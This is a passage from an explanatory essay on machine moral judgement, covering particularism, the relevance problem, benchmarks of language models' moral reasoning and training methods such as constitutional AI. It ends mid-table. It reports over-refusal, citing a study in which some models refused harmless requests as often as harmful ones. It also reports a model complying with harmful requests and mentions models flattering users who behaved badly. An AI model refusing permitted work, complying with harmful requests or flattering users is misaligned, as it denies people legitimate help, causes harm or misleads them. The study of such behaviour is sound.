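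McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to discuss how people learn to follow a rule. A pupil who has been taught to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008. His answers up to 1000 fit the rule his teacher meant, but they also fit a different rule. We are confident that real pupils won't do this, and on McDowell's account our confidence rests on a shared human sense of what is similar to what.

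The problem McDowell described is also familiar in machine learning. Any finite set of examples is compatible with many ways of judging new cases. When Delphi gave unreliable answers about genocide that creates jobs, it was extrapolating from everyday cases in a way that almost no person would.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, goes further. Particularists deny that morality depends on principles. They see principles as at best "crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need, according to *Moral Particularism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Dancy's main argument is that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one context and against it in another. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark is funny is often a reason to make it, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and an especially strong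 reason if the mood is too sombre.

This is a good objection to models that give each fact a fixed weight. Let f be 1 if the remark is funny and 0 if it isn't, and let o be 1 if it is offensive and 0 if it isn't. With positive weights a and b, compare two ways of scoring the remark:

score = af − bo

score = af(1 − o) − bo

In the upper formula, humour counts in a remark's favour even when the remark is offensive. In the lower formula, it counts only when the remark is inoffensive, as Dancy's view allows. But the lower formula is still a rule, so reasons that vary with context are compatible with principles as long as they vary in a regular way. Philosophers who defend principles have made the same reply to Dancy.

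The more direct reply to McDowell is that a model can learn from examples without anyone writing rules. His argument is a serious problem for top-down machine ethics, but his account of moral teaching sounds similar to bottom-up training. The pupil sees what to do in a few cases, with some explanation, and then handles new ones. Training on bare verdicts leaves out the explanation, and a model doesn't share human nature. But pretraining gives it a vast record of what people find rude, cruel or funny, which is probably why Delphi needed so few labelled items to do well.

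Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give a reason to expect that there is something to learn. They describe someone who learns that an act broke a promise and calls it wrong, then learns that it saved a life and calls it right, then learns that it cost many more lives and calls it wrong again. Their case against particularism can be set out in four steps:

1. We learn moral words from a finite number of cases.
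2. We then apply them to new cases, and other people usually understand what we mean.
3. This would be inexplicable if the cases had nothing in common for a learner to pick up.
4. So the facts of a case determine its moral description according to some pattern, even if the pattern is too complicated to state.

A particularist can answer that only someone who already has a moral outlook can see what the cases have in common. Ignoring a greeting, asking about a stranger's salary and pushing into a queue look nothing alike until you think of them as rude. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defends a version of this view, on which the acts a moral word applies to need not share any natural feature, and concludes that Jackson and his co-authors have no compelling argument against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that their argument ultimately depends on defining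 moral terms in descriptive terms, which no particularist would accept.

Work on machine ethics can continue without settling this dispute. A language model learns "rude" from text in which people have already described acts in moral language, rather than from measurements of people's movements, so it can pick up similarities that have no simple physical description.

It is harder to say whether the available data are enough to recover the pattern. A situation with 20 relevant yes-or-no facts can take about a million forms, and one with 30 about a billion. The Norm Bank's 1.7 million items couldn't cover a billion forms even if every item were different. So a model has to generalise from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones that resemble them, and the labels alone don't determine which resemblances matter. People have this problem too, but they can ask why a verdict changed, and the answer may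 rule out many wrong guesses at once.

More labels wouldn't always help. As with preferences, labels can depend on context missing from the data, which can keep a model from recovering the pattern. If the annotators share a prejudice, the model will learn the wrong pattern.

A trained network is a finite set of instructions for turning descriptions into verdicts, which raises the question of whether a network that never went wrong would show that morality can be codified. Particularists could say no, because a moral principle is supposed to explain why acts are right or wrong, and a list of parameters does not. Such a network would be harder to reconcile with McDowell's claim that applying any set of rules mechanically will eventually give results that strike us as wrong. Testing cannot settle the matter, because a network that has passed every test so far may still go wrong later, as Wittgenstein's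 pupil does when he continues a number series past 1000.

McDowell's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect strange mistakes in unfamiliar cases, and to doubt that a high score on familiar ones shows that a model has understood the point. It doesn't show that learning from examples must fail.

Particularists have their own difficulty with learning from examples. Jackson (2016) explains in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* that they can't infer that a fact which matters in an imaginary case must matter in the same way elsewhere. According to *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy thinks examples are still useful because experience of particular cases can remind us of the sort of importance a fact can have. This suggests a modest use for a labelled dataset. A case about a missed call can prompt an adviser to check whether anyone was relying on the person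 who missed it, though it doesn't settle what follows if someone was.

### The relevance problem

Checking whether anyone was relying on the call is sensible once you have thought of it. But how does anyone, or any program, know what to check? Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as the manipulation of representations according to rules that one could write into a computer program. This approach has a long-standing difficulty called the frame problem, or the relevance problem. Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, argue that it has important consequences for what morality is like and for how people master it. For a machine that applies moral rules, the difficulty is this:

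1. Almost any fact can matter morally in some situation.
2. So nobody can draw up a finite list in advance that covers all the facts that could matter.
3. Nobody can examine every fact of a situation either, because there are too many.
4. A machine that applies rules to a fixed list of facts will therefore miss some that matter.

The day of the week, for example, made no difference in the case of the woman who pushed in at the deli, but it determines whether the hospital technician may ignore his boss, because he is on the emergency rota only at the weekend. If you added "the day of the week, if the person works shifts" to the list, you would also need entries for religious holidays, custody arrangements and bin collection days.

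Language models avoid part of the problem because they don't start with a list. They process the whole message, and training adjusts how much each part affects the reply. Irrelevant details can therefore affect it too, as they did when unpleasant stories or the forum's language changed a model's verdict. The message also includes only the facts its writer chose, perhaps without thinking, to mention. A model that processes every word still has to identify which missing fact is worth requesting.

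One reply is that people face the same problem, yet they can answer the phone without first considering every fact. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* examines the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that the frame problem puts the most interesting activities of the mind beyond computational modelling. The paper traces this conclusion to a standard of rationality that nobody could satisfy, and recommends replacing that standard with one that somebody could satisfy, at least in principle.

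Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a standard of this kind, resource rationality, which measures how well someone uses limited time and attention. By this standard, you can reasonably let the phone ring without considering every possible emergency. Doing so is less reasonable if you are on call, because checking takes a few seconds and a mistake could have serious consequences.

People manage by learning what to pay attention to. McDowell gives the example of someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She knows about both, but her friend's trouble stands out to her as the fact to act on. McDowell thinks much of what we call a good outlook on life is seeing the right fact as the one that matters. In Blum's train example, Joan noticed that fact while John missed it.

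But "trained attention" names the ability without explaining it. Dancy has called it a "contentless ability" to discern what matters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people sympathetic to particularism want to say more than that. An engineer needs a fuller account too. But if people can discern what matters without a complete list, the lack of a list can't be what stops a machine from doing so.

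The training may stop a model from learning to notice which facts matter morally. People learn this partly because others complain when they are overlooked. If you forget that your sister looked after you when you had flu, she may remind you. A one-line labelled example doesn't teach a model to pick out the relevant facts, because it contains almost no irrelevant ones. Comparisons of replies to long messages can teach this, but only if the raters noticed the decisive fact themselves.

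## How machine moral judgement is tested

Few tests of machine moral judgement contain decisive facts that are easy to overlook, so few can reveal that a model overlooks such facts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar sorted 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. Thirty-seven (54%) used artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems, 24 (35%) used staged everyday scenarios, and 14 (20%) used real-world cases such as forum posts. The counts add up to 75 because some papers used more than one kind of case.

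The table shows how some common choices limit what a good score can tell us.

| What researchers did | Share of papers | What a good score can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Used artificial dilemmas | 54% | How the model handles relationships, history and options nobody has listed |
| Staged everyday scenarios | 35% | Whether it would find the relevant facts among irrelevant ones |
| Compared answers with a reference standard | 75% | Whether the standard was right, or another answer equally reasonable |
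| Used a fixed set of cases | 96% | Whether the model had already seen the cases in training |

Cases drawn from existing sources, such as forum posts, avoid some of these problems, but the person posting has already recognised a moral question and written it up. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers who pick out the relevant features in advance do 99% of the work and test the model on the last 1%. The percentages are rhetorical. By their count, only one paper, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021), gave models unfiltered information. In it, programs played text-based games by reading descriptions of places and objects and typing what to do next, without being told when a moral question had come up. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from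 MINT Lab, a research group that includes Lazar, steering the programs with a model's common-sense moral judgements reduced immoral behaviour by 39% without making them worse at the games.

### Right answers for the right reasons

About half of the papers (48%) asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the stated reasons had produced the verdict. A model might tell the hospital technician to ring back "because you're on the emergency rota" when it would have recommended this regardless of the rota, which would show moral performance without moral competence. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, Nature, 2026) is based on this distinction. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May told his university's UAB Reporter (2026).

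The distinction matters in practice because a model that always recommends ringing back gets the technician's case right but gives bad advice to someone whose boss rings every evening about nothing. Haas and colleagues expect competence to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when very many people use it.

Haas and colleagues name several obstacles to testing models for moral reasoning. One, the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data without doing any itself. Models have read the standard puzzles and the commentary on them, so the researchers want new cases whose expected answers models can't guess. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own child's half-brother.

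Moral multidimensionality means that a judgement depends on many interacting considerations. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore propose varying both relevant and irrelevant facts within the same case. For example, a tester could write the technician's message with and without the emergency rota, and with rain or sunshine outside. A competent adviser's answer should depend on the rota but not on the weather.

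Models' moral judgements can also change with how a question is presented. In one case that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Oh and Demberg concluded from their own relabelling experiment that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. The roadmap recommends testing each case with several wordings and formats.

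A model that passed many such tests would be less likely to be a facsimile, but no finite number of tests could rule that out. The test writers also face the relevance problem, because they must know in advance which facts matter.

Pluralism is harder to deal with, because moral norms differ between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global initiative. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints without having a stable one of its own. A model that gives different advice in France and Vietnam could be following local norms or just agreeing with whoever is asking.

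May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, although he thinks future ones might. But he says that tests for moral competence don't exist yet, which is a better reason to withhold judgement than to deny that current systems have it.

### Can a benchmark measure ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark could measure how ethical a system is. A benchmark needs a set of cases and a standard for scoring the answers. Researchers often use moral dilemmas as the cases, but philosophers design these to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so they have no right answer. If researchers instead use the majority's answer as the standard, as they could with the Moral Machine data, the score measures agreement with the people who took part. Calling that score "ethical" means inferring what ought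 to be done from what people say.

Scoring answers as morally correct also assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts we can be right or wrong about. Philosophers disagree about this. Emotivists think "that's wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, and error theorists think all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni say researchers can't take realism for granted, but they don't say who is right.

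A program can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns, although unicorns don't exist, because the pictures themselves are real and give the program something to match.

They add that a benchmark would fail even if there were moral facts, because rare situations are endlessly varied and a system may do the most harm in one that no test included. They are particularly worried that a company could use a high score to advertise its self-driving car as more ethical than a competitor's.

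This is a convincing case against the advertisement, but not against testing. A test can find clear faults without covering every situation, just as a driving examiner can fail someone for going through a red light without seeing them drive on every road. Most everyday questions aren't dilemmas in the philosophers' sense, and some answers to them are bad on any plausible view. A test can also find faults without assuming any moral facts, for example when a model tells each of two quarrelling sisters that she did nothing wrong.

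Snoswell and colleagues share the doubts about right answers. They would instead test whether a model's verdicts fall within the range of reasonable disagreement, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. Only 10 of the 69 papers assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. This standard still requires a moral judgement about where the reasonable range ends, and many societies once placed slavery within it.

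### Everyday dilemmas and forum posts

LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about a system's values than its ethics, because that makes people ask whose values they are. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) is a test of values. It gives models fairly simple everyday conflicts with fixed options, and the researchers infer from a model's choices which values it favours.

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers have made good progress in testing whether models share people's moral priorities, but have neglected to test whether models can work out what those priorities require in practice. A model may rank family above leisure, as you do, and still fail to infer that your sister's unusually late request could mean something is wrong.

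In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (2025), Sachdeva and van Nuenen had seven models judge more than 10,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. MINT Lab reports that the models disagreed enormously. Llama 2 found the poster at fault in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the poster in 86.9%. Agreement between models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

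Most of this disagreement wasn't random. When a model judged the same posts again, agreement with its earlier verdicts was 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Claude, but only 0.37 for Llama 2. So two models can each be very consistent and still disagree with each other.

Raw agreement with the forum can also mislead. The forum cleared about 72% of posters in the winter of 2022–23, so a model that cleared 86.9% of them at random would match about 63% of the forum's verdicts through "not the asshole" verdicts alone. No single model came close to the human consensus, but the seven models' pooled verdicts did, presumably because the harsh and lenient models cancelled each other out. These models are several generations old, so the study is better evidence about how to test models than about how today's models judge.

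*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether newer models can pick out the relevant facts in a case. The researchers added irrelevant material to each of 1,000 cases and checked whether the model still listed the same morally relevant features. There were too many cases for human judges. The researchers also decided against having one model mark another, which they compared to "having the students mark each other's homework", because they would first have to know that the marker was morally sensitive.

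In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), an essay on his group's research, Lazar reports that models did well on a test of moral sensitivity in short written cases. They did much better than some models had in the group's earlier experiment with hidden clues. He writes that moral sensitivity in such cases "basically seems solved", but acknowledges that the test may be too easy.

Another limitation is that the test measures whether a model's list stays the same, not whether the list is right. John never notices that the woman on the train is uncomfortable, so he would leave her discomfort off his list both times and still get full marks.

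### Marking the reasoning

MoReBench (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to checking what a model noticed. Philosophers wrote its marking schemes, which contain 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral cases. The criteria cover the considerations and reasoning a good analysis should include, so two analyses can both score well even if they reach different conclusions. According to MINT Lab, models met 77.5% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those on logical reasoning.

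*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that such results make models look worse than they are. The philosophers had written marking schemes listing criteria, whereas the models had written free analyses, and nobody knows how well a philosopher's free analysis would score. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write marking schemes too, and used a language model to check how much of the philosophers' schemes the models' schemes contained. The table gives results for five of the seven models, on 100 cases.

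| Model | Score for free analysis | Share of philosophers' scheme captured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |

This shows that the models can list most of the considerations a philosopher would when asked to. But two small models did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so either this knowledge is now very common or the test is lenient. The test gives a scheme credit for each of the philosophers' points it includes, which favours long lists. The score for free analysis matters more to someone who wants advice, because she will read an answer rather than a marking scheme.

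The models' schemes also contained at least 2.26 unique points for every point unique to the philosophers' schemes. Most of the models' unique points were about how to reason or frame the problem. The philosophers more often mentioned particular consequences, including effects on relationships and trust, which matter a good deal in everyday cases.

Zhu and Lazar then examined the philosophers' criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the criteria too specific and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

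Some of the original criteria were probably unfair. Zhu and Lazar found that a single criterion often combined several demands, such as that a solution be "suitable and humane", so a response could meet one and get no credit. But making criteria more general makes them easier to meet. If the technician's case had the criterion "notices that he is on the emergency rota", a rewrite might say "considers his professional duties". A response could meet the rewritten criterion by mentioning professionalism and still tell him to go back to sleep.

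Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their conclusions apply to structured cases and explicit analysis. A model that does well on these could still fail in a messier setting where nobody has asked it to look for moral considerations. Zhu and Lazar also don't claim to show that models judge for the right reasons.

### Making room for a third answer

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a dilemma allows more than two answers. They took 307 two-option dilemmas, about half based on film plots and the rest on situations an AI system might face, and added a compromise and a reframed option to each. A compromise keeps something important from both sides, while a reframed option changes the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original left out. If your sister asks for help on Saturday, you could compromise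 by offering the morning or reframe the problem by finding her a sitter.

Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma. The people chose one of the added options about 60% of the time. If the test had offered only the original two options, people would often have had to choose an answer they didn't prefer.

People chose the added options about equally often whether a person or GPT-5 had written them (60.4% and 62.2%). The models chose those written by people 41.0% of the time and those written by GPT-5 82.0%. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, so this doesn't prove that authorship caused the difference. But people's choices hardly varied between the groups, which makes it plausible that the models were responding to a familiar style. A researcher who uses a model to write the answers in a moral test may unknowingly make some of them more attractive to models.

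Choi and colleagues also asked models to write alternatives. Evaluators generally preferred these to the human-written ones, but found a trade-off between how well constructed an alternative was and how practical it was. The models were also told to look for another option, an instruction people don't get in everyday life.

In a 2026 study of kidney allocation, Hosseini and colleagues let models toss a coin instead of choosing between two patients. The models seldom did, although people are often torn over such cases. A test that forced a choice would have hidden this difference, because people and models alike would have had to name a patient. A coin toss is still ambiguous, since someone may choose it because she can't decide or because she has firmly decided that a lottery is the fairest way to treat two people with equal claims.

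### Asking people which answer is better

When there is no agreed set of right answers, researchers can ask people to compare a model's answers with human ones. Seven of the papers in the survey did this with some form of moral Turing test. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues asked people to guess whether a person or a machine had produced a moral evaluation. A machine could fail that version because it writes more fluently than most people, which would not show that its judgement is worse. Other researchers ask people which answer is better. Snoswell and colleagues report that models sometimes match or beat people on this measure, and May notes that many people prefer an AI's reasoning to that of the Ethicist, the New York Times advice column.

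The ratings in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) are evidence that people find the model's advice good, and the title limits the claim to "perceived" expertise. Christian Terwiesch, who also compared a model's advice with the Ethicist's, told Scientific American that the advice's appeal is hard to separate from how the model delivers it. Lazar is now sceptical of such ratings, including those his own group once relied on, because length and style often influence people's choices.

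The larger problem is that preference optimisation trains models to write answers that people prefer, and these tests then measure which answers people prefer. If raters like a confident tone, training will make the model sound confident and its test score will rise. If raters overlook the technician's rota, the model can learn to overlook it too without scoring lower.

The judges in a moral Turing test usually have no stake in the outcome, so they avoid the bias of users who rate advice about their own quarrels. Researchers could make comparisons more informative by telling the judges the fact that decides the case before they read the answers, or by including judges who have heard the other person's account of the quarrel.

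### From test answers to conduct

People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict their behaviour only modestly, and there are reasons to expect something similar of models. Lazar distinguishes knowing which actions the reasons support from being disposed to act accordingly, and says that his group has mostly studied the former. In one of its experiments, models had to choose between statements, which let the researchers check whether the models' preferences were consistent. He says he wouldn't expect a model's real conduct to match its choices in that experiment.

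A model's answers to one kind of question may not even predict its answers to another. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that compared the moral values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract with their judgements of concrete cases. The abstract answers accounted for 1–10% of the variation in the judgements, compared with 17–38% for people. If a model's abstract answers about fairness reveal so little about how it judges an unfair act, they are unlikely to reveal much about how it treats a user. But both models are old, and the figures may differ for current ones.

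Giving models realistic requests is more informative, because a model could write an excellent essay on when a rule loses its authority and still refuse to help a tenant get round an absurd one. *Blind Refusal*, by Lazar, Pattison and Manuali, tests whether models will help people get round rules that are unjust, illegitimate or absurd. They based the cases on requests from online forums, made sure that helping would harm nobody, and added other requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok agreed to many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two kinds better.

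Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified the values that the company's model, Claude, expressed in several hundred thousand conversations with real users. Because no test-writer chose the situations, a study like this can show which values come up in ordinary use and in what sort of conversation. It can also show whether a value that a model endorses in tests ever appears in its advice.

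Labelling the values in a conversation can't show whether the advice was good. If the technician doesn't mention the rota and Claude tells him to get some rest, the response looks kind. A model that supports a user's values may be respecting a reasonable choice or flattering someone who has behaved badly, and the label could be the same. To tell the difference, someone would have to read the conversation closely and find out what the user had left out, perhaps by asking the user's boss or sister. A company can't easily do that without breaching its users' confidentiality.

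## Building with principles, reasons and explicit context

Better tests could show that a model overlooks the technician's emergency rota, but developers would still have to decide what to change. They could collect more verdicts and comparisons. They could also add something that these leave out, such as written principles, an explicit description of the circumstances, or reasoning about what the people affected would accept. Researchers have tried each of these approaches, and all of them still use people's verdicts or preferences at some stage.

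### Written principles

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. Developers write a document, called a constitution, that describes how a model should behave, and use it in training. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) summarise the procedure in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the constitution and writes a revised version, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. They then sample new answers from the fine-tuned model, evaluate them against the constitution, and use the results to fit a reward model for reinforcement learning.

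Suppose the constitution includes the principle "Consider people who aren't part of the conversation", and a user asks whether she was wrong to turn down her sister for the third time. The model's draft says that she doesn't owe anyone her weekend. The model might then criticise the draft for ignoring the sister, and revise it to add that the sister is probably hurt. Later, the model compares a comforting reply with a candid one and picks the candid one because it fits the principle better.

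That choice enters the reward model just as a rater's would. A language model now makes many of the comparisons by consulting a text, although in the original version people supplied those about helpfulness. Strong training can also amplify a slight leaning in the judging model, as it does with a slight majority among raters.

The written principle has an advantage over a rater's click, because anyone can read it and object to it. But it doesn't specify how much the sister's feelings should count, or whether her children's interests matter too. Those judgements depend on what the judging model learned from ordinary writing and from earlier training, which may have included people's preferences.

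Companies also differ in the written guidance they give their models. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Strict rules make behaviour easier to predict and check, but they can't cover every situation. For example, "Encourage exhausted users to rest" is good advice for most people but not for a technician who is on call. OpenAI's Model Spec gives more prominence to an order of authority, in which OpenAI's instructions outrank those of businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' instructions outrank the user's. This order helps when instructions conflict, but it doesn't help in the technician's case, because the technician's boss hasn't given the chatbot any instructions.

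OpenAI has also developed a training method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason explicitly about the user's request and the company's policies before it answers. In constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its answers during training, whereas a model trained by deliberative alignment also works through the policies each time it responds, so every answer takes more computation. Levine and colleagues say that such reasoning makes models more helpful and less harmful, citing OpenAI's own report on its o1 model.

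This result doesn't show that written principles improve everyday judgement, because refusing to help with a crime is a different skill from judging a family quarrel. Claude did better than OpenAI's models in Lazar and his co-authors' test of unjust and absurd rules, as you might expect given Anthropic's emphasis on judgement. But so did Gemini, and the companies' models differ in many ways besides their written principles.

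Applying a principle requires recognising the cases it was meant for. When researchers prompted models to be less validating only when appropriate, the models couldn't do this reliably, though training a model on a principle may work better than putting it in a prompt.

### Combining verdicts with principles

Developers can also apply principles after a model has given its verdict. Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version of Delphi that collects many judgements related to a question, looks for contradictions among them, and keeps the most consistent set. They hoped it would catch mistakes like Delphi's answers about genocide that creates jobs.

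For example, the system splits "shooting a bear to save your child" into the main action, "shooting a bear", and its purpose, "saving your child". GPT-3 writes paraphrases such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". Delphi then judges the original description, the paraphrases and the two parts.

A separate model, COMET, generates common-sense inferences about the event, such as that the person needed a gun and wanted protection. The system searches these inferences for morally important terms and applies rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, which cover killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving, among other things. Gert tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people use implicitly.

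All these judgements become points in what Jiang and colleagues call a moral constraint graph, with a line between any two that contradict each other. A standard optimisation program then chooses which judgements to keep by maximising

total weight of the judgements kept + number of contradictory pairs not kept together.

Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from the rules have a weight of 1. The table gives a simplified version of the bear case with invented verdicts.

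| Judgement | Source | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting a bear to save your child | Delphi | Neutral | 3 |
| Defending your child by shooting a bear | Delphi | Neutral | 3 |
| Shooting a bear | Delphi | Negative | 1 |
| Saving your child | Delphi | Positive | 1 |
| Saving a life outweighs killing here | Rule for the whole event | Neutral | 1 |
| Do not kill | Rule for the whole event | Negative | 1 |

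The flat rule against killing contradicts the three neutral verdicts on the same event. (Shooting a bear can be bad in itself and still be excusable when your child is in danger, so we assume no other contradictions.) Keeping everything scores 10, the sum of the weights. Dropping the flat rule loses 1 point and gains 3, for the best available total of 12. Neutral then wins a vote among the five remaining judgements, with three. The published demonstration of the bear case also ends with "neutral".

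Under these weights, Gert's principles supply additional judgements that are weighed with the rest and can be overridden. Dropping a judgement lowers the score by that judgement's weight and raises it by one point for each contradiction removed. The system therefore drops a rule's verdict once it contradicts two of the remaining judgements, but dropping Delphi's verdict on the whole event cannot improve the score unless that verdict contradicts at least four.

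A principle can also get more than one vote, because Jiang and colleagues implemented each principle in several ways and each version adds its own judgement. The published graph for "mass genocide for greater good" contains two verdicts based on "do not kill" and two based on impartiality, and the system correctly outputs "negative". But a designer could increase a principle's influence just by writing more versions of it, much as near-copies of a reply can change the winner of a Borda count.

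The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged queries that had been difficult for Delphi, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank, the collection of mostly everyday verdicts. The principles therefore helped with the unusual cases they were meant for but slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary ones. Both tests measured agreement with crowdworkers, so a principle that corrected a mistake most of them shared would have lowered the score.

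Jiang and colleagues reasonably count transparency as a further benefit. A developer can see which judgements produced an answer and correct a faulty rule, which is much harder with Delphi alone. The system also resembles reflective equilibrium in rejecting judgements that don't fit the rest, but it does so separately for each question and never revises the principles. It can also use only what it has been given or can infer. If somebody asks about "ignoring my boss's phone call", a rule against causing pain won't help unless something suggests that a patient is waiting.

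### Learning which circumstances matter

In the hybrid, researchers decide which considerations deserve a rule. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) try to learn this from people's verdicts with a system called COMETH. They used GPT-4 to help write 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 participants, most of them French or Spanish, judged 50 scenarios by choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support", so about 17 people judged each scenario.

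COMETH handles each action separately and puts scenarios together when people judged them in similar proportions. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The judgements were 17.6% blame, 23.5% neutral and 58.8% support, which fits three, four and ten people out of 17. The system compares these proportions with the average for an existing group, using the same kind of divergence that keeps a model close to its starting point in preference optimisation:

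D = Σ P(v) log[P(v) / Q(v)]

Here P(v) is the share of people who gave verdict v on the scenario, and Q(v) is the average of that share across the scenarios in a group. One group had averages of 8.1%, 33.2% and 58.7%. The farmer scenario's divergence from this group is about 0.06 (with natural logarithms), below the limit of 0.12, so the scenario can join it. If no group is close enough, the system starts a new one. It also merges groups that become very similar.

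The groups are based only on how people judged the scenarios. Stealing bread out of hunger and stealing a file to expose a crime could end up in the same group if both divided people in the same way, even if the reasons differed. A language model then looks for circumstances that the scenarios in a group share and other scenarios lack. The system learns how strongly each circumstance predicts each group. For a new scenario, it checks which circumstances are present, picks the most likely group and gives that group's most common verdict.

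You can inspect the result, which is an improvement on a bare label. For euthanasia, for example, explicit consent points towards a group of cases that people supported. But the language model has to identify the circumstances correctly. In the published example, the list for the farmer's case includes "Armed attacker", although the sentence mentions only a stranger walking towards a barn. If the model added the weapon, COMETH reached the participants' verdict using a fact that wasn't in the sentence. Some participants may also have imagined a weapon, which would explain why so many supported shooting the stranger.

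COMETH's answer matched the most common human verdict about 60% of the time. When Morlat and colleagues simply asked the same three language models for a verdict, the models matched it only about 30% of the time. There are three possible verdicts, so this baseline is no better than random guessing. COMETH had also learned from the survey's answers, while the models had to guess what the participants would say. Wording may explain some of the gap as well, since Morlat and colleagues report that one model's results ranged from 41% to 64% depending on the prompt. A rule that always gives the most common verdict for each action would be a more demanding comparison.

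People agreed more about euthanasia and killing to protect than about stealing and protest. Only some of these scenarios resemble everyday life, and all of them are short descriptions in a consistent form. The COMETH results are evidence that grouping cases by circumstances can help small models predict verdicts, but they don't show whether a similar system could pick out a relevant circumstance, such as the emergency rota, from a technician's complaint about his week.

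### Asking what people would agree to

Levine and colleagues suggest contractualism as a different source of moral guidance. This is the view that people with different values can work out what to do by asking what they would agree to under fair conditions. The theory is appealing for everyday conflicts because it requires attention to the person who isn't asking the question. It's also very demanding, since neither a person nor a chatbot can bring everyone together to negotiate each decision.

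Under their proposal, resource-rational contractualism, AI systems should use shortcuts that approximate such an agreement and put in more effort only when it's worth it. The table applies some of these shortcuts to a phone call from your boss outside working hours.

| Method | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Actual bargaining | You and your boss discuss which calls you should answer |
| Virtual bargaining | The system imagines what you, your boss and anyone who depends on the call would accept in this case |
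| Universalisation | The system asks what would happen if everybody in your position ignored such calls |
| Precedent | The system follows people's judgements of similar calls |
| A rule | "You needn't answer outside working hours unless you're on call" |

Universalisation means asking what would happen if everyone did the same, a question that predicted people's verdicts on jumping a queue. Levine and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as ways of following precedent, so they would keep learning from labels and preferences as one method among several.

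They see rules as stored results of earlier agreements, which helps explain when an exception is justified. An "emergency vehicles only" sign exists so that help can get through. It may therefore be all right to drive a doctor past it in an ordinary car, and wrong to drive an ambulance past it to visit a friend. Similarly, if the rule about phone calls exists to protect your rest without putting anyone in danger, it shouldn't apply when the hospital needs its only available technician.

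One way to define the ideal agreement is the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies everybody's gains:

mutual benefit = Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Each Δu is how much better off one person is with an agreement than without one. Suppose you and your boss are choosing between three arrangements, with invented gains.

| Arrangement | Your gain | Boss's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
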